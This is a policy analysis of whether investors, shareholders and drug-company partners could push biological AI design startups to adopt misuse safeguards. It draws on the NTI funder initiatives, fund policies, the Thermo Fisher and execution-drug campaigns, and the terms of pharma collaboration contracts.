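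A typical venture fund lasts around ten years, and its managers hope to sell their shares before it ends. If misuse happens after they sell, someone else takes the loss. In principle, buyers should notice the risk and pay less, which would give the fund a reason to deal with it early, but only if buyers examine misuse when they value a startup. Firms that expect to raise another fund also have a reputation to protect, though an incident several years after a sale may not damage it much.

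Finally, a fund that insists on managed access may lose the best startups to funds that do not, and no model would be safer as a result. Venture investors put more than $50 billion into life sciences in 2024, up from $33 billion the year before, according to ImpactAlpha, so a popular founder probably has alternatives. A standard clause in the NVCA model documents would reduce this problem, because founders would meet the same request from most investors. The model clause on harassment shows that the industry can adopt a common condition with no direct financial purpose.

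A self-interested investor therefore has good reason to ask for limits that cost little and barely delay the product, such as a misuse plan, customer checks on a service that already requires an account, or the exclusion of viral data from a model for industrial enzymes. The investor has much less reason to insist on months of laboratory evaluation or to forbid a release that would make the company famous.

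### What became of the investor working group

NTI tried to put Friedman's idea into practice. One of the five working groups it planned for 2019 was on financial incentives for biotechnology investors. According to NTI's fact sheet, the group would include technology leaders and venture capital and private equity investors in new companies. It would encourage early-stage investors to pay for biosecurity throughout a company's growth. Friedman had suggested a pilot with at least one leading investor or company and listed questions for a working group to answer, such as how investors viewed biosecurity and how to convince them it was worth paying for.

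The investor group seems to have started slowly. In April 2019 NTI brought experts to London to advise two of the other groups, one working on a seal of approval and the other on standards for funders, investors and publishers. NTI's account of the meeting mentions financial incentives for investors only as further work that the discussions would inform. It lists publishers, funders and insurers among the participants, but no venture investors.

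According to NTI's page on the wider initiative, all five groups started in 2019. The later activities it lists include work on DNA synthesis screening, a new international biosecurity organisation and safeguards for AI tools, but no pilot with investors or report from the investor group. NTI may have held private conversations that produced no results, or decided that its small staff could achieve more on synthesis screening.

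Carter and DiEuliis's interviews for the US National Defense University at about the same time suggest why progress was difficult. They consulted 37 people from industry and 19 policy experts and officials. Four of the contributors came from investment firms, including DCVC and Civilization Ventures, and one of the four attended the project's workshop. Industry participants said repeatedly that biosecurity was not an industry priority and that investors gave it "very little attention". Most of this testimony about investors comes from other people, and it predates the current generation of biological AI models.

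According to the same interviews, however, venture investors with little interest in security quickly became more aware of it once a rule could block their deals. In late 2018 the US government tightened its reviews of foreign investment in American companies, and Chinese investment in US biotechnology then fell dramatically.

Investors were also unintentionally favoring a business model that makes misuse harder. Carter and DiEuliis heard that a large share of recent money had gone to companies that work closely with a few big customers instead of selling a tool to anyone who wants it. An attacker would struggle to use such a service unnoticed. Investors preferred this model for commercial reasons, so their preference does not count as stakeholder pressure.

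### Who joined the Bio Funders Compact

NTI's next attempt covered funders of all kinds. On 20 June 2024, it launched the Bio Funders Compact with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development (CEPI, *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*, 2024). Signatories promise to review biosecurity and biosafety before they fund a project, check on it afterwards, and put a named person or team in charge. They also agree to write a plan for keeping these promises and to share what they learn.

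None of the three signatories listed in NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* is a conventional venture fund. They are CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, the grant-maker that commissioned the Epoch AI census. The closest is the Global Health Security Fund, a Geneva nonprofit that supports impact investment, which seeks a social benefit as well as a return. Its director, Andrew Nerlinger, is also a venture partner at the investment firm Bill Wood Ventures, according to Building Bridges' *Andrew Nerlinger*, but that firm is not listed as a signatory.

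The meetings that NTI and CEPI hold for funders have drawn similar participants. For the first, in October 2024, NTI named participants including the Kavli Foundation, Open Philanthropy, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA. At the second, in May 2025, funders discussed AI design tools and stressed fair access and responsible use, according to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*. NTI named no venture fund in either account.

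Investors could still borrow wording from NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), which suggests clauses for funding agreements. These would require recipients to follow biosecurity rules, report accidents and disclose changes of plan that create new risks. They would also let the funder inspect laboratories, audit procedures, and suspend or end support after a major violation. Unlike a diligence question alone, the clauses would give the funder both a condition and a way to check that it is met.

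The clauses suit a biological AI startup poorly for two reasons. A venture investor has usually paid the whole round at closing, so it can't suspend the next instalment as some grant-makers can. The suggested reviews also concentrate on physical biology, and cover computer-based research with potentially harmful uses "when transitioning from digital designs to physical biological systems". A company that only trains and sells models could therefore largely escape them, much as it escapes the federal policy. HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders* describes NTI's more recent guidance as covering projects with infectious agents, toxins and other hazardous materials.

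### What investors say they want

The venture firm Juniper has published an investment policy with a biosecurity condition. Luciani and Kan's *How We Think About Ethics in Bioindustrial Investing* explains how the firm chooses companies that use biology to make materials, chemicals and other non-medical products. Juniper will not invest in a company whose main business is or depends on DNA synthesis unless the service follows recognised standards for checking sequences and customers. It also rules out biological weapons and any work whose aim or foreseeable effect is to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent.

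Juniper's rule on DNA synthesis comes close to full stakeholder pressure, because Juniper wants the limit, has money to offer and refuses to invest without it. Juniper might not notice if a company stopped screening later, though, since Luciani and Kan describe the exclusions as part of due diligence and mention no inspections after the investment.

Juniper is less strict with protein-design tools. It asks their founders how someone could misuse the product and what screening, customer checks and policies they have. These questions are part of a review covering six topics, including animal welfare and ecological effects, and no topic is pass or fail. A founder with no safeguards could therefore still receive money, although a bad conversation might discourage the partners from investing.

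The difference probably comes from the lack of an agreed standard for models. An investor can ask whether a DNA synthesis company follows recognised screening practice and get a fairly clear answer. For a protein-design model, the investor would have to decide for itself which data to exclude and which users to approve, which a generalist fund is unlikely to do well. If biologists and developers agreed on a standard for models, Juniper could add it to its exclusions by changing a sentence.

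Air Street Capital is closer to the subject, since it cites experience with drug-design companies such as Recursion, Exscientia and Profluent. Its essay in Air Street Press, which seems to date from late 2024, is a rare statement of what an investor in biological AI thinks about misuse. The firm calls the technology inherently dual use and takes state weapons programmes seriously, particularly North Korea's, but it doubts that terrorists could easily use AI design tools to cause large-scale harm. One of its examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that failed to make effective biological weapons despite having money, land and a trained biologist.

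The firm sees no reason to slow down AI biology and opposes over-regulation, but it supports designing strong safety measures. It reviews 25 proposals by other researchers, including managed access and model evaluations, and considers them probably worthwhile against known pathogens but less certain to work against entirely new ones. It does not say it will ask its own companies to adopt any of them. This fits the break-even example, since an investor who thinks an attack is unlikely will put the chance of a ruinous incident well below the level at which a costly safeguard pays. However, the essay relies partly on tests of language models from 2023 and 2024, and the firm may have changed its mind as models improved.

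Air Street offers money for defence, and its essay invites founders working on biodefence to get in touch. Lux Capital, which also backed EvolutionaryScale, has shown a similar interest. In Lux Capital's *The nightmare specter of designer bioweapons*, the firm's podcast host, Danny Crichton, interviews the founder of Aclid, which helps DNA makers screen their orders. Crichton argues that the ability to manufacture biology has outpaced the means of filtering out dangerous requests. An investor can agree and see a market for screening software without asking the model developers it funds to change anything.

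### Funding defence is different from limiting a model

OpenAI is the best-known investor in biological defence. In October 2025 Valthos, a New York company building software to detect and respond to biological attacks, announced $30 million from OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux Capital (*OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding*, 2025). The next month OpenAI led a $15 million round in Red Queen Bio, which looks for new biological risks and develops defences against them. By September 2026 Red Queen had raised $36 million in total and was designing antibodies against influenza, with its first clinical trials planned for 2027 (Constantin, *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI*, 2026).

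Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the aim was to make the whole system more resilient. He argued that more technology is one of the best ways to deal with risk, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board member, Nicole Seligman, also had personal interests in the deal because they had invested in Red Queen's parent company and were due to receive shares in Red Queen. OpenAI said that neither took part in approving the deal.

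These investments could save many lives. An antibody that stops a new strain of influenza is useful whether the strain came from a farm or a laboratory. But the investments don't limit anyone's model. A protein-design startup can release its weights while its investor launches a biodefence company, and the release may increase demand for defence. Red Queen says it never makes dangerous pathogens or does dangerous gain-of-function research, which modifies organisms in ways that could make them more harmful. This policy fits its stated mission, and Reuters does not report that OpenAI required it.

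In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million of public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two companies pledged up to £200 million of this in credits and model access rather than cash. This support helps defenders, but it gives neither company a say over what a biological AI startup releases.

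### The search for an actual requirement

A brief web search in late 2026 found no venture term sheet that makes funding depend on a misuse limit. Juniper's rule on DNA synthesis comes closest among the published fund policies and essays discussed here, but it does not cover developers of AI models. Sengupta and Samani report that some investors have begun to ask about containment, incident response and internal oversight before they invest, but do not name these investors or say that any turned a company down over its answers.

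The failure to find a term sheet is weak evidence, since term sheets are rarely public. The lack of published policies is somewhat more informative. A fund that required safeguards on AI models would have good reason to advertise it, since that might attract careful founders and reassure the institutions that fund it. Investors can put concerted pressure on an AI company when they want something badly enough, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they pushed for Altman's return. Venture funds probably do not require misuse limits as a general policy, though individual investors may have negotiated a few in private.

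## When shareholders and drug makers restricted other products

Investors may rarely ask biological AI startups for misuse limits because few have considered it, or because they doubt any company would agree. Two older cases from the life sciences suggest that companies sometimes do. Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large American maker of laboratory equipment, stopped selling DNA identification kits to police in two regions of China. Several drug makers tried to stop prisons from buying their medicines for executions. In both cases, shareholders and human rights groups had pushed for restrictions.

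### Thermo Fisher's DNA kits in Xinjiang and Tibet

Police use the kits to turn a blood sample into a DNA profile to compare with others in a database. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that Chinese police were taking blood from people with no connection to any crime, and were especially targeting Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Thermo Fisher replied that "it is not possible" to monitor the use of all its products (Wang and Moreau, 2024). In February 2019 it announced that it would stop selling the technology in Xinjiang, after a New York Times investigation and more than a year of questions from campaigners and members of Congress, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thermo Fisher’s Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China* (2019). Later that year, the US government banned unlicensed sales of American goods to most police agencies in Xinjiang.

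The New York Times' *China Still Buys American DNA Equipment for Xinjiang Despite Blocks* (2021) found that Chinese resellers had continued to sell Thermo Fisher equipment to police in Xinjiang, with sales of at least $521,165 to eight police agencies since May 2019. Thermo Fisher said its authorised distributors had agreed to a process meant to prevent such sales, and that these resellers were not in its system. Yves Moreau, a Belgian professor who does not speak Chinese, had found several of the contracts by searching the web in the evening.

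In August 2022 Tibetan police agreed to buy more than $160,000 worth of Thermo Fisher's kits and parts through a broker, according to The Intercept's *Tibetan Police Bought Thermo Fisher DNA Equipment, Chinese Government Documents Show* (2022). Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group, estimated that the authorities had taken DNA from between 919,000 and 1.2 million Tibetans since 2016. When a congressional commission asked about the sales, Thermo Fisher's chief executive, Casper (2023), replied that the order would cover only about 4,000 samples a year, far too few for mass collection, and said he was confident that police were using the products for ordinary casework. His arithmetic was a reasonable defence of that one order, but it did not answer the campaigners' objection that a police force collecting DNA on such a scale could not be trusted with the kits at all.

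Campaigners rallied in Boston during the company's annual meeting in May 2023, and nearly 80,000 people wrote to Casper, according to Free Tibet's *Thermo Fisher halts DNA equipment sales to Tibet*. A group of investors including Azzad Asset Management then filed a shareholder proposal for the 2024 meeting. They asked for a yearly assessment of how sales of the kits to police, both inside and outside Tibet and including sales through third parties, might affect human rights, according to the text published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of socially minded investors.

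The proposal never reached a vote because Azzad withdrew it in December 2023, after Thermo Fisher promised to end sales in Tibet by the end of the month, with controls like those for Xinjiang. Silver, who saw a copy of the letter, reported this in *Thermo Fisher halts forensic tech sales in Tibet*. According to the International Tibet Network, the promise covered sales through third parties, and management agreed to keep talking to the campaigners and investors. In return for a ban in one region, the investors gave up a request that would have covered police sales everywhere. The official results of the May 2024 meeting (Thermo Fisher Scientific, 2024) list only one shareholder proposal, on an unrelated matter, so nobody knows how much support the human rights proposal would have won.

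It is unclear how much the proposal contributed to the ban. Thermo Fisher said it had decided to leave Tibet in mid-2023, "based on a number of factors" that it did not name. The proposal cites an article from August 2023, so if the company's date is right, the investors probably finished the text after the decision. But they had raised the issue at the annual meeting in May. The proposal may have done more to make the company put the decision in writing, with a date, than to cause it. Members of Congress had also been pressing the company, and they could threaten export controls, whereas the investors could only request a report.

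Critics wanted much more. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called on the company to stop selling the kits throughout China, according to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* (2024). Wang and Moreau asked for independent audits of the company's Chinese customers, with published results. Until the Associated Press contacted the company in August 2025, its website still advertised kits to Chinese police as designed for a population including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans", according to Kang's *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (2025).

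Police in Xinjiang may not have needed an American supplier. In October 2026 the US government restricted imports from the Chinese sequencing company BGI and two affiliates, accusing them of helping the Xinjiang authorities build genetic surveillance, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026).

### How drug makers tried to keep medicines out of executions

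American states that execute prisoners by injection have relied on drugs made for patients. When sodium thiopental, one of these drugs, became hard to get, many states switched to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold as Nembutal to treat severe epilepsy. Lundbeck asked prison authorities to stop using it for executions, but they continued.

Human rights groups wanted Lundbeck to ban sales to prisons in its distribution contracts. Its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, refused in March 2011. The company sold about 50 million doses a year and said distributors could not track every vial. "We don't believe it will work and we will not do it," he told the Associated Press, in a report reproduced by Death Penalty News (2011).

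On 1 July Lundbeck announced very similar restrictions, in a statement reproduced in Hands Off Cain's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011). The company would supply Nembutal only through a specialty pharmacy programme, review every order before shipping, and refuse prisons in states that were carrying out executions by injection. Each buyer had to sign a form promising to use the drug itself and not to pass it on without Lundbeck's written permission. Wiinberg said the company could not make guarantees, since it had never sold to prisons directly.

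In the meantime, the Danish pension fund Unipension had sold all its Lundbeck shares, partly because it was dissatisfied with how the company had handled the matter, according to IPE, a magazine for pension funds. ATP, Denmark's largest pension fund, had asked the company to clarify its policy (World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *Pressure mounts on Lundbeck to halt supply of execution drugs*). Lundbeck's earlier refusal shows that it had not planned the change all along, which makes this better evidence of outside influence than the Tibet case. But campaigners and investors were pressing the company at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

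Campaigners then moved on to other manufacturers.

| Company | What investors did | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lundbeck | Unipension sold more than $8 million of shares, and ATP asked for clarification | Reviewed every pentobarbital order from July 2011 |
| Hospira | A Danish doctors' fund sold €6.4 million of shares, and the manager of the Dutch fund ABP held talks | Changed its distribution to keep potassium chloride out of prisons |
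| Mylan | DJE Kapital sold $70 million of shares, ABP sold its last €9 million, and PGGM held talks | Barred its distributors by contract from supplying drugs for lethal injection |
| Pfizer | New York State's pension fund repeatedly raised financial and legal concerns | Restricted the resale of seven drugs in May 2016 |

Selling shares was not always enough. The doctors' fund sold its Hospira stake after the company failed to respond to its concerns. Hospira changed its position only later, after talks with ABP's manager, IPE reported. ABP had less success with Mylan and sold its shares after nine months of discussions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Mylan eventually yielded after talks with PGGM, another Dutch pension manager (IPE). The investors who stayed may have been more persuasive, or the earlier sales may have made the threat of further sales more credible.

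Some of the pressure came from the investors' clients. Jens Erhardt, DJE's managing director, told NBC News that clients would cause problems if they found out the firm held shares in a company supplying the drug. Reprieve, a British human rights charity, had alerted DJE to the issue. A similar campaign could put pressure on a venture fund through the pension schemes and endowments that supply its money.

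Pfizer had acquired several possible execution drugs when it bought Hospira in 2015. It restricted sales of seven drugs to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers that agreed not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections (BioSpace, *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*). Reprieve gave New York State's pension fund some of the credit for the decision (pharmaphorum, *Pfizer bans use of drugs for lethal injections on US death row*). With Pfizer's decision, all 25 manufacturers with US approval to make potential execution drugs had declared their opposition to this use (Dyer, 2016, *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*).

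The controls made the drugs much harder to buy but did not end executions. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* says that states could no longer buy the traditional drugs, and that some stopped executing prisoners while others tried new mixtures. Reprieve had campaigned for the controls and so had reason to stress their success, but California's internal records also suggest a shortage. Officials there estimated that the drugs for one execution would cost about $4,193, but according to BioSpace, a 2014 email discussed buying 200 grams of one drug for an initial $500,000, provided that nobody disclosed the supplier's name.

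States also got around the restrictions. Some had stockpiled pentobarbital before Lundbeck acted, according to a hostile open letter in Hands Off Cain's *LUNDBECK, THE LONE COWARD KILLER*. Nebraska obtained sodium thiopental that the Swiss company Naari had made in India and given to a middleman to send to Africa for medical use. Naari demanded it back, according to *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection* in The Pharmaceutical Journal. The federal government later used pentobarbital for executions in 2020 and 2021, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas.

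### Do the same conditions hold for AI models?

Thermo Fisher and the drug makers could list the customers to refuse, such as the police of two regions or prisons in particular states. Nobody can make such a list of the people who might use a protein-design model to make a toxin, because they may be anonymous or have ordinary accounts at respectable laboratories. The alternative is managed access, which requires checking every honest customer as well.

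The harm was also visible. Executions are public events, and Chinese police posted their purchases online, so outsiders like Moreau could catch what a company had missed. Misuse of biological AI models is still mostly a future risk. Campaigners have no victims or purchase records to point to, so shareholders would have to act on a forecast. Waiting for a visible case could be disastrous if the misuse involved releasing a pathogen.

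It also mattered that little revenue was at stake. The Tibetan order was worth less than a hundred-thousandth of Thermo Fisher's 2017 revenue of $20.9 billion. China as a whole supplied 10% of that revenue, according to Biometric Update's *Thermo Fisher and American genetics expert awaken to misuse of DNA technology*, and the company kept selling to police elsewhere in the country. Nembutal made up less than 1% of Lundbeck's sales, and Lundbeck kept selling it to hospitals. A startup could block a few plainly dangerous requests at a similarly low cost. Withholding model weights or leaving viral data out of training could cost it far more, because the model may be all it has to sell.

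Both campaigns lasted more than a year, and their organisers gave investors evidence and a specific demand. Biosecurity groups such as NTI have worked more on standards and voluntary commitments than on campaigns against particular companies. The protest over AlphaFold 3 was large and well organised, but it asked for more openness. Campaigners would also need different methods for private startups. Thermo Fisher and the drug makers were listed companies, so small shareholders could file proposals and pension funds could attract some publicity by selling their shares. Neither is possible at a private startup, but its few investors can make demands directly through funding conditions and board seats.

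Finally, the sellers still controlled the supply. A police laboratory with a DNA sequencer must keep buying kits, and a prison's drugs expire. Stopping sales therefore has more effect as time passes, even if the buyer has a stockpile. Released model weights don't run out or expire, so an investor who demands a limit after the release can affect only later models.

A model that runs on the developer's servers is much more like a controlled drug. The developer can refuse an order, as Lundbeck did, and can cut off a customer immediately. It can also record every request to its model, whereas Wiinberg objected that drug distributors could not follow every vial. If an investor or outside auditor can inspect those records, the investor can check whether the company is keeping its promise, which Azzad could not easily do in Tibet.

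This is a good reply to the claim that software cannot be controlled, and it makes hosted models the most likely place for investor pressure to work. Resale is still a problem, because a customer can share an account or pass on a finished design, much as brokers passed on DNA kits. The developer also has to recognise a dangerous request, which is harder than recognising a prison's order for drugs.

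Substitutes may be an even bigger problem. The campaign against execution drugs had to win over 25 approved manufacturers, and regulation made it hard for new ones to enter the market. Developers of AI models face no such barrier. Universities have released many biological models openly, so someone refused by one startup may be able to download a model that is good enough.

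## What pharmaceutical partners check, and how their demands affect access to models

A drug maker that hires a biological AI startup may be one of the startup's few customers, and could use that position to demand limits on misuse. By contrast, the drug makers that tried to keep their medicines out of executions were restricting their own customers. The few public contract terms mostly protect commercial secrets, although secrecy also reduces the number of people who can use a model.

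### How a deal works

A deal usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that a drug could act on to treat a disease. The startup uses its model to design molecules that should bind to the target. The drug company then tries to develop one of the best designs into a medicine.

The drug company pays a sum when it signs, and milestone payments if the work reaches set stages, such as a clinical trial or regulatory approval. If a drug reaches the market, the startup also earns royalties, a share of sales. In return, the drug company usually gets the exclusive right to develop and sell the resulting drugs. The two sides also have to agree on who may use the data each brings and the data they produce together.

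Fortune (2024) reported the terms of Isomorphic's deal with Eli Lilly. The law firm Goodwin (2024) announced the terms of Novartis's deal with its client Generate:Biomedicines, an American company that designs protein drugs with AI. Two deals from 2026 follow the same pattern. Bloomberg's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026) reports Lilly's deal with Insilico Medicine, an AI drug developer listed in Hong Kong. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports Isomorphic's deal with the American company Merck.

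| Deal | Upfront payment | Possible later payments | What the drug company gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isomorphic and Lilly, January 2024 | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion, plus royalties | Small-molecule drugs for several targets |
| Generate and Novartis, September 2024 | $65 million, including $15 million for shares | More than $1 billion | Protein drugs for agreed targets |
| Insilico and Lilly, March 2026 | $115 million | About $2.6 billion, plus royalties | Exclusive worldwide rights to potential medicines |
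| Isomorphic and Merck, November 2026 | Undisclosed | Milestone payments and royalties | Small-molecule designs for one cancer target |

Lilly's upfront payments to Isomorphic and Insilico are less than 3% and about 4%, respectively, of the most each company could receive from Lilly, excluding royalties. Most drug candidates fail, so Lilly will probably never pay much of the rest. A startup therefore needs to keep its partner interested for years.

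A successful project can also lead to more work. Novartis began with three difficult targets at Isomorphic, according to Isomorphic Labs' *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations*. Pharma Focus Europe's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Novartis Collaboration Expansion* (2025) reports that Novartis agreed in February 2025 to add up to three more programmes on the same financial terms. A drug company could ask for a misuse limit when negotiating such an expansion, much as an investor could before a new funding round.

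Most of these contracts stay private, but Generate filed its agreement with Novartis when it prepared to go public. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists it among the documents attached to Generate's registration. Law Insider's *Collaboration and License Agreement* reproduces the text, with many commercial terms blacked out.

The contract gives Novartis a lot of power over the project. Generate keeps the $50 million fee whatever happens, but Novartis alone decides whether to put a molecule forward for development, which would trigger a milestone payment. Novartis also has the final say, within certain limits, on the joint committee that oversees the research, and it can end the agreement at will.

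Novartis has less power over Generate as a whole. In the first quarter of 2026, Generate:Biomedicines reported $7.2 million in revenue from its programmes with Novartis and another drug company, Amgen, about an eighth of the $57.8 million it spent on research and development. Generate also had $516.6 million in cash and similar assets, mostly from its stock market listing that March. The revenue figure may understate how much partners matter, because companies usually spread an upfront payment over several years in their accounts, and a deal with a well-known drug maker can help a startup attract investors. Still, a drug company probably has much more influence over a small private startup than over a company with half a billion dollars.

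### What a drug company checks before it signs

A drug company first checks whether the model works. According to The Pharma Letter's *Chai Discovery enters AI collaboration with Eli Lilly*, Lilly evaluated a set of designs from Chai Discovery before the two companies announced a partnership in January 2026. Chai is a San Francisco company that builds AI tools for designing molecules.

The rest of due diligence mostly concerns problems that could later make the drug company lose its medicine. A dispute over who owns an invention could block a drug after years of trials, so lawyers check whether a university or former employer has a claim. They also ask where the training data came from, because some licences forbid commercial use. AlphaFold 3's terms also forbid using its output to train similar models. Scientists check the quality of the data, since a model trained on unreliable measurements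 will produce unreliable designs.

Security specialists check whether the startup can protect the drug company's information. A rival that learned which targets the company was pursuing could start work on the same ones. Lawyers check compliance with export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain technologies and materials abroad. These laws cover some pathogens and toxins, so this is probably the routine check closest to biosecurity. Large drug makers often expect their contractors to follow a supplier code, which sets standards on matters such as bribery and working conditions.

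Several of these checks could cover misuse with little extra effort. A drug company that asks where the training data came from could also ask whether the data include human viruses and who can use the resulting model. The Novartis contract shows that a drug company can regulate a startup thoroughly when the drug company's own assets are at risk.

| What Novartis wants to prevent | What Generate must do | Effect on misuse |
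| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks of its data | Store the data in a secure part of its systems, admit only relevant staff, record their access, and delete the data when the research ends | Makes theft harder, but does not restrict what authorised staff design |
| Other companies seeing its designs | Label the sequences from the project and remove them from any results that outsiders receive | Filters out Novartis's secrets but not dangerous sequences |
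| Unsuitable subcontractors | Get Novartis's consent before hiring any that the research plan does not list | Gives Novartis a say over who does the work |
| Breaches of law or of its own standards | Obey applicable law and follow Novartis's guidelines on third-party risk | Depends on what the law and guidelines require |

The unredacted text of the contract's sections on research, governance and licensing does not mention biosecurity or the deliberate misuse of Generate's models. This is weak evidence about what Novartis asks for, because a condition on misuse would fit more naturally in the guidelines on third-party risk, the export-control clause or a supplier code than in a plan for designing proteins.

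The contract is better evidence of what Novartis could do. To protect its own data, Novartis attaches conditions to something Generate needs and can verify part of the result, for instance by requiring written confirmation that Generate has deleted the data. It could require Generate to screen designs for toxins in much the same way, but it may not want to. Like an investor, Novartis would bear little of the harm from another customer's misuse, whereas a leak of its data would hurt it directly.

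Novartis has some reputational reason to care about misuse of Generate:Biomedicines' models, since Generate announced their partnership publicly. But the contract generally forbids Generate from identifying Novartis as a source of the data in its platform. If someone misused a model improved with data from the joint project, the public might never find out about Novartis's contribution.

### How commercial secrecy restricts access

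These deals tend to keep models on the startup's own servers. In a partnership announced in January 2026, Isomorphic Labs does the computer predictions and design, while Johnson & Johnson does the laboratory tests (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). In a similar deal, Merck supplies data and receives designs. A drug company can get what it needs from such a deal without running the model itself.

Under Generate's contract with Novartis, Novartis may use the molecules but has no right to use or access the platform directly. Generate doesn't have to share its "models, algorithms, protocols, weights and code", or anything that would help Novartis reconstruct them. Novartis can't use its final say on the joint committee to get around these limits.

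Those terms protect Generate's secrets from Novartis. Generate must also filter Novartis's sequences out of results, so that no one else learns them. This duty continues after the contract ends. It would be very hard to meet if Generate released its platform's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model privately and Generate couldn't check the output first. However, Generate blacked out the definition of its platform, so readers can't tell which models it covers, and Generate may be free to release some that it doesn't.

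To use a closed model, an attacker has to steal it, get a job at the company or become a customer. But commercial secrecy differs from a deliberate misuse limit in several ways.

As with Isomorphic's IsoDDE, the protection ends when secrecy is no longer profitable. If competitors build a better model, the startup may release its old one to attract attention. If the startup goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the weights to the highest bidder. In either case, the model could be as useful to an attacker as before. A contractual duty like Generate's can delay a release, but only Novartis can enforce it, and Novartis has no reason to do so once its own sequences have lost their value.

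Secrecy also doesn't prevent misuse by people who already have access. Generate has to record who opens Novartis's data, which would help it catch a thief. Those records would not show that an employee had designed a toxin with the same model, unless Generate also examined the designs. The deal offers some protection, because both companies agree on the targets and the joint committee reviews each research plan every quarter. An employee would have trouble passing off an unrelated toxin as part of a plan, but could still work on it outside the project.

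Outside scientists have trouble testing a closed model, too. Scientific American reported that researchers who build open tools had to guess how IsoDDE achieved its results. This may slow copying, but it also means that nobody outside the company can assess the model's dangers without permission.

Sometimes a partner wants more people to use a model. Lilly runs a platform called TuneLab, which lets smaller biotechnology companies use AI models trained on Lilly's research data. Under a second agreement with Lilly, Chai Discovery offers companies on TuneLab some of its technology, including a tool for designing small proteins. The Pharma Letter reports that a link with the software company Benchling gives more than 1,300 biotechs access to other TuneLab models. Chai can still keep its weights private while serving these companies. But as more companies use a tool, its owner can rely less on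 knowing every user personally and has a greater need for proper checks.

A startup whose model is its most valuable asset would usually keep it closed even without pressure from drug companies, so that pressure is probably not the main reason startups keep their models closed. A partner's demands do make the decision harder to reverse, and they may matter most to a startup that was considering an open release for scientific prestige.

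### Why some drug companies need models without limits

Like vaccine and antiviral developers, many gene therapy developers need models that handle viruses well, because their therapies use a modified virus to carry DNA into a patient's cells. A common choice is adeno-associated virus, which infects people but is not known to make them ill. An AI developer that excluded data on all viruses that infect humans would lose data on this virus as well as on smallpox.

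The developers of the DNA model Evo, a predecessor of Evo 2, made such a broad exclusion when they left out viruses known to infect eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals, plants and fungi. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 20 experts on design tools, biosecurity and related subjects. Some worried that removing data would make models worse overall. Many also doubted that it would prevent harmful designs, because developers build these models to perform well on examples outside their training data. The developers of OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, removed broad groups of protein shapes from the training data and found only a limited effect on how well the model predicted those shapes.

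The two concerns partly conflict. If a model can fill in the missing knowledge about viruses, neither a vaccine maker nor an attacker loses much from data exclusion. If it can't, the exclusion gives real protection, but much of the loss falls on the vaccine maker. OpenFold's result makes the first case more plausible for predicting protein shapes. It is weaker evidence about designing a whole virus, and nobody had tested Evo on tasks involving the excluded viruses when Carter and colleagues wrote.

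Filters that block requests for suspicious designs will sometimes hold up a drug project that has cost the partner tens of millions of dollars, because many drugs, like many toxins, work by binding to a human protein.

None of the deal announcements above mentions a drug company asking a startup to remove a limit. The idea that drug companies would want fewer limits is inferred from what their products require, and it applies to some companies more than others. Merck's project with Isomorphic, for example, concerns cancer, where data on dangerous viruses would usually matter much less.

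Public health work creates a similar need. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced in July 2026 that Isomorphic had set up a unit to design drugs and other countermeasures for governments and nonprofits during outbreaks. DeepMind was also giving trusted researchers access to its latest systems for designing vaccines. A company that promises to help with a new virus needs models that are good at virology, so it has to control who uses them rather than weaken them.

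Custom models might let a startup serve vaccine makers without giving every customer the same capabilities. Chai Discovery agreed to train a model on Lilly's data for Lilly's exclusive use. A startup could similarly leave human viruses out of its general model, then fine-tune a private copy on viral data for a vaccine maker. Unlike a developer that releases its weights, the startup would know the customer and control the server. It would have to guard the private copy more closely than the general model.

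### Could identity checks satisfy both sides?

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a way to give drug companies capable tools without giving them to everyone. It argues that nobody can yet reliably predict from a protein's sequence whether it is dangerous, so developers should put more weight on who is designing it. It borrows the idea from banks, which must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions.

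Under the proposal, a scientist applies for access through an institution such as a university, a hospital research centre or a drug company's research division. The institution confirms the scientist's identity and role and vouches for the project. The company that hosts the model decides which institutions to trust, and sets stricter standards for more dangerous models. It refuses anyone on government lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and restricted companies, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

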